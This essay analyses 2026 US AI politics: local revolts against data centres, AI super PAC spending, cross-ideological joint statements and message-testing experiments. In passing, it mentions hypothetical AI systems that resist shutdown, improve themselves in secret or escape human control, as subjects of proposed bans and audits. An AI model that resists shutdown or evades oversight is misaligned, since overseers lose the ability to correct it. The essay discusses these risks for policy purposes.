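While Congress argued over state AI laws, residents across the country were going to council meetings to oppose data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI runs on. The largest ones use as much electricity as a city. A developer usually needs local officials to rezone land, supply water or grant a tax break, so a small town can refuse a project that the federal government wants.

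Opposing a data centre requires no view on what AI can do. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless can object to diesel generators behind her house, and so can a neighbour who expects superintelligence by 2028.

### What residents object to

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) attributes opposition to data centres partly to their demand for water and electricity, their size, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes electricity prices as the main worry. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that others are angry about pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

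Many residents also distrust the people making the deals. Developers often keep the name of the company behind a project secret, and some ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In Texas, a tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser from El Paso said that rural counties saw the same people closing their schools and giving billions to data centres.

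These are alternative arguments, and the rules residents propose reflect this. In November 2026, voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves the power to veto any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water daily. These limits do not depend on what a data centre's computers are used for.

### Chandler, Arizona

Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, restricted data centres in 2022 after years of complaints about a constant hum from an existing one. In 2025 a New York developer, Active Infrastructure, asked the city to rezone a site for a large AI data centre.

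Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who co-chairs the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, spoke for the project at a planning meeting that October. She used the inevitability narrative, arguing that federal preemption was coming, so Chandler should approve data centres while it could still decide how and where companies built them. Residents replied with complaints about noise, water, power and the small number of permanent jobs.

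On 11 December 2025, the council voted 7–0 to reject the project. Council member Christine Ellis said she had asked Sinema what was in it for Chandler. The council didn't have to decide whether Sinema was right about Washington, because the possibility that a city may later be forced to accept a data centre is a weak reason to want one now. Chandler also had little land left and hoped to use it for employers with more jobs, so the project might have failed even without protest.

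Sinema's forecast had still not come true almost a year later. Even the federal law that President Trump requested on the day of the vote would have left state rules on data centre infrastructure in place.

### The size of the movement

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked, and a delayed project may still go ahead. In the following three months, the total blocked or delayed was $98 billion.

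Polls show broad opposition, though the level depends on the question. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten were opposed. Opinion may have hardened between the two surveys, but seven in ten of those who took a side in the first were also opposed.

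On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures in ten states, and 40 went against the industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists them by type:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
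| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a rezoning or another step towards a project | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement for developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 results have no legal force, and four of the rejected rezonings were in one city, Wilmington, Ohio. In most towns that vote on data centres, people already object to one. Even so, the margins were large. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported restrictions in ten cities and villages and won all ten votes, several with more than 70% support. One of the ten was Urbana, in a county that Trump carried easily in 2024.

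The new governors' plans may affect the industry more than the local bans. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, campaigned for a moratorium on construction until the state passes new rules. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that analysts expect Texas to provide 41% of new American capacity in 2028, and that nearly two-thirds of that year's national total could face delays. Most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

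### The dispute over water

Local campaigns do not need to make claims about AI, but they still make factual claims, and some have been badly wrong. The best-known error is in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the district's entire population.

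Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, noticed that this was implausible and published a long criticism in November 2025. The calculation had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Hao publicly acknowledged the mistake, thanked Masley and issued a correction.

Google's permit would have allowed it to use up to 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day. That is 166 litres for each of the district's roughly 88,000 residents, close to what a person might use at home. The corrected ratio of Google's permitted use to the residents' use is therefore about one to one. Masley's own estimate was lower, at about a fifth of the residents' use.

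Masley has also argued that the wider public greatly overestimates AI's use of water. A widely repeated estimate from 2024 was that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used about half a litre. In 2025 Google put a typical text request to its Gemini model at 0.26 millilitres, roughly two thousand times less, although that figure excludes the water that power stations use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, a few per cent of what the country's golf courses use.

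Masley is right about the national totals, but a local council has to consider its own river or aquifer. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supply of The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. A resident there could accept those totals and still reasonably oppose another data centre.

The effect of data centres on electricity bills is also more disputed than either side tends to admit. A new data centre can force a utility to pay for power stations and lines, but it can also share the cost of the existing grid with other customers. The Berkeley laboratory found that growing demand tended to lower a state's average electricity prices in the years up to 2024. Yet the independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, blamed data centres for about $9 billion of extra costs in a single year. Both findings can be correct, because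 growing demand can lower prices while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once that capacity runs out.

### Did the errors cost opponents support?

There is no sign that Hao's mistake about Cerrillos weakened opposition to data centres. She corrected her book late in 2025, and opposition grew over the following year. In September 2026, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported a poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects. Opposition might have grown faster without the mistake, but most voters had probably never heard of Cerrillos, and those who had could still object to the noise from data centres.

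The campaign in Cerrillos didn't depend on the faulty comparison. Residents had been fighting the project since 2019, during a long drought, using the figure of 169 litres of water a second from Google's own application. In February 2024, more than a year before Hao's book came out, a Chilean court partly revoked the permit. Google then said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

Another weakness of the water argument is that developers can often save water by using more electricity for cooling. A campaign that talks only about water may therefore lead to a data centre that uses less water, rather than stop it from being built. Opponents who also care about power, noise and tax breaks are harder to satisfy.

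Errors may damage opponents' credibility more among the few people who check the figures. A council's lawyer or a utility engineer who finds one figure a thousand times too high has good reason to doubt the next one. Opponents can protect themselves by quoting the permit for the data centre they oppose, which is usually more relevant than any national estimate and easier for officials to confirm.

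### What the AI campaign groups spent

The midterms were the first general election in which groups focused on AI spent heavily. Most were super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. By 6 November they had reported spending $72.3 million on races, according to Gage. Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million of this and the Tech Right spent $27.9 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, which counted $79 million across 68 seats.

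| Group | Who is behind it | What it wants | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, among others | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, among others | Binding safety rules with support from both parties | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
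| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | To punish allies of the AI industry | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and two unions of teachers and professors | To make AI-industry money "politically toxic" | All five of its targets lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so the industry was paying for both sides. The reported totals also leave out some of the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept investigation that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

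Much of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores's past work at Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir. The group wanted to stop state AI laws but chose to talk about immigration, presumably because it expected few Democrats in Manhattan to vote against a candidate because he supported regulating AI.

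Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is some evidence of how money can hurt a single candidate, but it is little evidence of whether voters wanted the rules Bores had written.

### What candidates told voters

By the autumn, Democrats had found a simpler message. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown told voters that Senator Jon Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Both Democrats won. According to Newsweek, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, about twice the reported total for all the AI groups.

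Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, said the election was about "costs and corruption". Companies were getting tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity, and voters could direct that complaint at data centres. Democratic groups also ran advertisements against Republicans who had voted in 2025 to block state AI laws.

Forecasts of catastrophe were also used, unusually, to criticise the people who made them. After winning re-election in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff said that the titans of Silicon Valley "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their own technology could cause extinction. Listeners can be angry at the executives for building the technology anyway if they believe the warning, or for frightening everyone if they don't.

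### Why the results are hard to read

Democrats would have done very well in 2026 without mentioning AI. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. He thought AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

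This makes the perfect records in the table less impressive. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had ten targets between them, counting Husted, whom both opposed, only once. Nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of those nine already had a 90% chance of losing, there would be a 39% chance of all nine losing even if the groups' money had no effect. The true figure would be higher, because candidates of one party tend to lose together in a wave.

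Public First is a better comparison because it supported candidates in both parties for the same cause. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than AI policy. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. If the national results count as a defeat for the industry's message, this one would have to count as a victory for it.

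A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who lost to Angela Gonzales Torres, a challenger from the left. According to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), one of her main lines of attack was the AI money that supported him. But voters were angry at established politicians for many reasons, and this was only one district.

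Newsweek also reported that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favourable to the AI industry, but it did not give the same figure for Republicans who won. This limits what the result shows, because if most of the party's members have such records, most of the losers will too.

Exit polls also don't show how many votes data centres changed. In one, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, pointed out that the issue still ranked last of the five in the poll. Merchant replied that voters see data centres, inequality and billionaires' influence as connected. Both points are fair, but they make the number of changed votes even harder to estimate.

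Most Republicans told pollsters that they opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, in a poll published by a climate campaign group. However, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) notes that voters preferred Democrats on almost everything.

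Reason, however, cites an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the message most in places where they were already struggling. A campaign could test these explanations by sending the message to randomly chosen households and comparing their votes with those of households that didn't receive it.

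The local ballot measures are much better evidence of what people think about data centres, because voters could reject one without choosing between parties. The results show that opposition is broad, but not that it can get candidates elected.

### From buildings to models

Some advocates hope that people who oppose data centres will also support rules for AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios that voters had sent "a clear message that they want rules for AI and data centers". Carson also speaks for Public First, so he had an interest in interpreting the results that way, and the 3 November elections did not include a vote on AI audits.

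Other evidence supports him. The Annenberg survey found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43% agreed. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) describes starting a campaign for Congress planning not to mention AI for several months, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week.

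Only some of the residents' reasons for opposing data centres also support rules on AI safety. High bills and noise are no argument for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Distrust of the companies is the most transferable reason. A person who resents a company for hiding its name from the town may readily agree that the same company should not be the only judge of its own safety. Recruiting people on that basis would be frame bridging, the kind of recruitment that requires least of newcomers, and it would not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. The AI Now Institute similarly urges campaigners to choose issues rooted in people's lives.

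Campaigners for AI safety rules face considerable obstacles in drawing on local opposition to data centres. Town councils can refuse planning permission but have no power to inspect the models, and a company that loses one site can train the same model at another. Safety campaigners and opponents of data centres also want different things. In 2025, Anthropic, the largest known donor to Public First, announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York. It can campaign for safety rules alongside people who oppose its data centres, but they would have trouble agreeing on a moratorium.

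Linking opposition to data centres with support for rules on AI models could also make those rules more partisan. When Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Most ordinary Republicans oppose a data centre near their homes, but their representatives tend to support the industry's expansion. A Republican senator who would vote for audits of AI models might vote against a bill that also restricted data centre construction.

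Governments can also satisfy many opponents without regulating AI models. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, though it failed. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium in Texas would end once the state passed a law on water, electricity, air and property rights. Such measures could meet all of residents' demands and still let companies open the data centres and train any models they chose.

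## Joint statements by people who disagree about where AI is heading

Judges on the same court often agree about who should win a case without agreeing on the theory behind the decision. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. One of his examples was a law protecting endangered species. Some people support such a law out of a duty to nature, some because species keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure plant may contain a useful medicine.

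The opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI laws had an agreement of this kind, although many wrote their own letters. Since then, several groups have tried to write a single statement that people with opposite forecasts about AI can sign.

### Bringing the idea to AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements between researchers who study present problems, like biased algorithms, and researchers who worry about far more advanced systems. They thought the method suited disputes that nobody can settle soon but that hold up urgent work.

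Stix and Maas suggested four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets governments or companies covertly shape what citizens think. On publishing norms, one researcher may fear fraud and another the open release of a dangerously capable system, but both can ask colleagues to consider the risks before publishing. Stix and Maas also expected policies written this way to last longer, because the policies would not assume that AI will improve and would still apply if it does.

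Their historical evidence is weaker than their argument. They blame a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 for some of nanotechnology's lack of political influence, and they credit a united group of experts with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But those experts shared a theory of nuclear deterrence and taught it to officials, so their success supports agreeing on reasons at least as much as it supports leaving reasons out.

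Stix and Maas warn of three problems with such agreements. Partners who never discuss their reasons don't know which future question will divide them, so the agreement may suddenly break. It is also a stopgap, and signing early may cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better policy. Finally, careless drafters may agree only on a vague principle. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas consider a vague agreement the worst outcome because it discourages open argument without producing a policy.

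### A preamble with one signature

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) separates the organiser's reasons from what everyone else signs. Only the institute signs the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships, and an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The other signatories "agree with the spirit" of 33 principles on human control, concentrated power, children and family life, personal liberty, and companies' responsibility for harm. A teachers' union can therefore sign without taking a position on whether anyone wants to replace humanity.

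The separation is incomplete. The preamble also describes the coalition as "united by a simple conviction", so the institute speaks for its partners in a text they didn't sign. Some of the principles reintroduce disputed claims. A ban on systems that can improve themselves or resist shutdown will seem most urgent to someone who expects such systems soon. A capability skeptic can still accept the ban, because a skeptic loses nothing by forbidding systems they consider impossible.

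According to NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026), the institute ran the process and convened the drafters, who included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. After several workshops, a larger group met in New Orleans in late January to approve the text. This was the conference where Bracy knew almost nobody. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people came, and that none knew who else was on the guest list until they walked in.

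The institute chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. At the meeting, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular principle, so only about five people can have not approved it. This figure is less impressive because the institute chose the guests, and people who disliked the idea had little reason to travel to New Orleans.

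The organizations that signed include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, TechEquity and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. The individuals include Steve Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Joe Allen of Humans First told NBC that the signatories ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

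The number of names means little, because anyone can add one. The public list for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a bus driver and a seventh-grader. Organisations with many members are better evidence, but their involvement can be misreported. Nguyen's article first listed the AFL-CIO, based on information from the institute, and was later corrected to name the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

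Three likely partners, the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and EPIC, did not sign, although the Future of Life Institute's web page for the meeting has biographies of their staff. They may have objected to particular principles, or they may avoid signing texts they don't control.

One signatory, the technology policy nonprofit Project Liberty Institute, published its reservations. It supports the declaration's "animating vision" but adds that some provisions on liability and on competition "will need elaboration". The liability principles would make developers pay for harm caused by "inadequate safety controls". Lawmakers would have to define "inadequate" and decide whether following the industry's usual practice excuses a company. They would also have to decide whether someone who releases a model for free is responsible for what strangers do with it. Agreeing "with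 the spirit" let Project Liberty Institute sign before anyone had answered such questions, and it may oppose the answers.

The declaration also avoids two of the year's largest fights. It doesn't say whether Congress should override state AI laws, and it doesn't mention data centres.

### Demands with a condition attached

One of the declaration's principles would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported nearly the same condition in a statement that the institute organised in October 2025.

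The condition lets people with opposite expectations support the same sentence. An optimist can sign because she expects scientists to solve the safety problem within a few years, and a pessimist can sign because he expects them never to solve it. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with the clause and 9% disagreed.

A few people in the industry also signed the October statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only chief executive of the eight companies it checked who signed. His signature weakens the argument that no Chinese company would consider stopping, though it doesn't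 mean that China would stop.

Adding the condition turns the disagreement about catastrophe into a disagreement about who decides when the condition is met. Scientists at AI companies know the systems best but have money at stake, while independent scientists often lack access to the newest models. Public support could mean a poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum, and the clause doesn't specify the country. Someone must also decide which systems count as superintelligence, since a company could always claim that its next model falls just short.

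In an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to add safeguards or stop development if its model shows a particular dangerous ability. Development continues unless that happens, whereas the superintelligence clause would halt it until the clause's own condition is met.

The default matters when experts disagree. Suppose a law sets up a panel of 20 experts and requires 16 of them to agree before anything changes. Any five members could then keep a ban in force if superintelligence is banned until the panel calls it safe, or keep development going if companies may continue until the panel calls it dangerous. The same divided panel would produce opposite results depending on the default. A campaign that can't win the argument about catastrophe may still get most of what it wants by choosing the default and who sits on the panel.

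Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known set of if-then commitments, shows what happens when a company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. The policy seemed to work in May 2025, when Anthropic added its safeguards against biological weapons. But the Center for AI Safety charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. A law with an outside judge would be harder to change, although companies would then lobby over who the judge should be.

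Conditions work best when someone can measure whether they have been met. An acceptable error rate in disability decisions is such a condition, because testers can compare the system's decisions with correct ones. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. Signatories who expect approval soon and those who never expect it would probably discover their disagreement when a company announced that it was ready.

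### What two opposite worldviews both support

In April 2025, two widely read works gave very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt new tools.

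In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and warn that mixing two of them may produce an inconsistent mess. But they consider agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. They argue that even the easy measures will be hard to carry out, and that if those fail, there is little hope for the radical ones.

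That July they and the *AI 2027* authors were among the people involved in attempts to pin down the dispute. A two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to the participants' surprise, failed to find any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a joint essay, which both sides edited until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, combines several shared forecasts with six points on policy:

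| Shared position | Where the two sides still differ | What a law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not behave as its makers intend | The *AI 2027* authors expect other controls to fail once AI is far beyond human ability | How much power a system may have, and who checks |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety | Which systems are critical, and what counts as control |
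| Require transparency, regular independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | No difference stated | Who chooses and pays auditors, and what follows a bad result |
| Build expertise on AI inside government | No difference stated | Budgets, and access to unreleased models |
| Encourage useful AI to spread through the economy | They disagree about how long the spread will stay gradual | Which uses to help and which to restrict |
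| Prevent rapid improvement of AI in secret | Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to slow it | What companies must report, to whom and how fast |

These are real agreements, and the one on audits is more specific than the usual call for responsible AI. It proposes that auditors evaluate systems during training as well as at the end, and that independent researchers who probe AI products get legal protection.

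For a legislator, the subjects missing from the list matter at least as much as those on it. The list doesn't include licensing, limits on model size, a pause or a treaty. It also leaves out legal liability, children, copyright, lost jobs, electricity and the concentration of power in a few companies. The authors don't mention preemption or competition with China. They would require transparency but don't say what a regulator should do if an audit shows that a model is dangerous, the issue that separated SB 1047 from SB 53.

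The group was also narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and agree that it will matter at least as much as the internet. Nobody in the group thought AI was useless, and nobody represented workers or parents. If Emily Bender had joined, the essay would probably have had to drop its point about encouraging AI to spread. A union representative might have added a point about jobs.

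Common ground can also be much more general. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs both a way of living with AI that leaves people meaningful agency and enough international stability to build that way of living. People could agree on both goals without knowing whether to support an audit bill.

### Shared forecasts that events overtook

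Some of the forecasts in *Common Ground* lasted less than a year.

The authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had found, without human input, the core of an algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some computing problems are. Laboratory science involves obstacles that mathematics doesn't, but the authors did not exclude mathematics from their forecast. They also wrote that AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods until it could match top humans at virtually everything. By late 2026, agents were often finishing day-long software tasks.

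AI has improved on benchmarks faster than they forecast. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing tests, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs that test, verified a perfect score by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The score on the standard setup was 70.3%.

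Other forecasts cannot be checked yet. The authors thought AI that matches top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029, as was the case in late 2026.

The policy points have held up much better, because none of them depended on a date. Companies still can't guarantee that their models behave as intended, and a model that makes discoveries on its own strengthens the case for outside audits. Secret progress has also become a more pressing worry, since the leading laboratories have stronger models than those they sell. Stix and Maas predicted this for policies that assume nothing about future capabilities.

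Two of the essay's points have become harder to apply. The authors supported spreading AI through the economy, and they expected industries to hand over tasks slowly, as companies became convinced that the systems were reliable. If companies adopt AI faster than they can check it, that advice needs more exceptions. The authors also gave control over a technology company as an extreme example of what AI must not have. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people direct and review the work. Whether that amounts to control depends on how carefully people review the work, and the essay offers no way to measure this.

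### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences, the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors, weakened its promises and lobbied for "self-serving regulation", and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

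The signatories are an even stranger mix than the declaration's. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants frontier development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants it to go as fast as possible. Émile Torres helped coin "TESCREAL", the label for the ideas that Torres blames for both camps. Constantin quotes a statement by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

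They could all sign because people can accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy whether or not they believe its warnings. Those who believe the warnings can be appalled that the company is building the technology anyway, while those who find them absurd can object that it uses them to sell shares. Senator Ossoff's remark about executives and their bunkers appealed to the same two audiences.

Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, so companies that take safety seriously should be among the leaders. If that is true, warning about a technology while building it isn't hypocritical. The statement's charge of hypocrisy depends partly on rejecting the claim that powerful AI is inevitable, or on thinking that Anthropic speeds up the race. It also depends on whether the company kept its promises, which readers can check without forecasting where AI is heading.

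The phrase "self-serving regulation" hides the largest disagreement. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. An accelerationist is more likely to suspect the company of wanting strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford, so one signatory might want to strengthen the same bill that another wants to kill. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had attacked a leaked Anthropic proposal in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company's head of federal affairs described the proposal as an attempt to put its published ideas into legislative language. The statement does not specify what such a bill should contain.

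The statement's only demand is that people "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power. An investor could respond by not buying shares and an employee by resigning, but a legislator has nothing specific to do. This vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign. Verdon would surely have left if the organisers had also demanded a pause, and so would Soares if they had demanded that the government leave AI companies alone.

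Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledge in *AISN #86* that the share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. The statement was published only a day before the sale, which left little time to change investors' minds, so the result is a poor test of the argument. The statement may matter more to Anthropic's reputation among people who care about safety. Nolan (2026) describes the company in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* as losing allies that helped make it, but that quarrel began well before November.

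The statement and the declaration also share many signatories, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. A few well-connected people can bring their contacts to one text after another, so these two long lists are weaker evidence of a broad movement than lists organised and signed by different people would be.

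### What changed in law

It is hard to credit any of these texts with producing a law. *Common Ground* resembles some legislation, but Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires published safety plans and protects whistleblowers, two months before the essay appeared. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The FRONTIER Act came later and includes independent audits, but Brundage and others had campaigned for audits separately, and Congress hadn't passed the bill by the end of November 2026.

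The closest thing to an official response to the declaration came from Florida. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the declaration, appeared on 4 March. Five days later, the institute reported that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The directive was not a law, and he and the institute had probably arranged it before the declaration came out.

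The declaration's supporters intended a less direct effect. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers alone, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined it. "You start with a statement of principles," she said. She may be right, but testing this would take a later campaign, and the signatories would have to agree on a bill.

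Unlike these statements, the 2025 letters against the ban on state AI laws named a clause that senators could delete. A senator who agrees with the spirit of 33 principles doesn't yet know what to vote for. The signatories could choose a principle that already resembles a bill, such as labels for AI-generated content or a requirement to test chatbots for the risk of encouraging suicide. Neither depends on a forecast about superintelligence, and Project Liberty Institute didn't mention either in its reservations.

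## Experiments on which arguments move the public

Organisations can sign a joint statement without giving their reasons, but a campaign for a law has to give voters at least one reason to support it. Since 2024, academics, pollsters and campaign groups have tested which reasons work best. Some measured whether people worry about a danger, some whether they support a policy, and a few whether they take any action. An argument can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

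### Ranking the warnings

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 warnings, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen warnings and picked the most and least compelling.

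On average, jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. The abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so mass death in itself doesn't seem to have been what put people off existential risk.

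This method can only rank messages against each other. Respondents must pick a worst message whenever they pick a best, so some theme would come last even if all 18 warnings would persuade everyone to visit their representative's office. A campaign can't learn from the result whether mentioning extinction loses supporters or just wins fewer than mentioning jobs. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

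Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they did not set out to belittle that fear. But they were arguing for campaigning on everyday harms, and the result favors that strategy.

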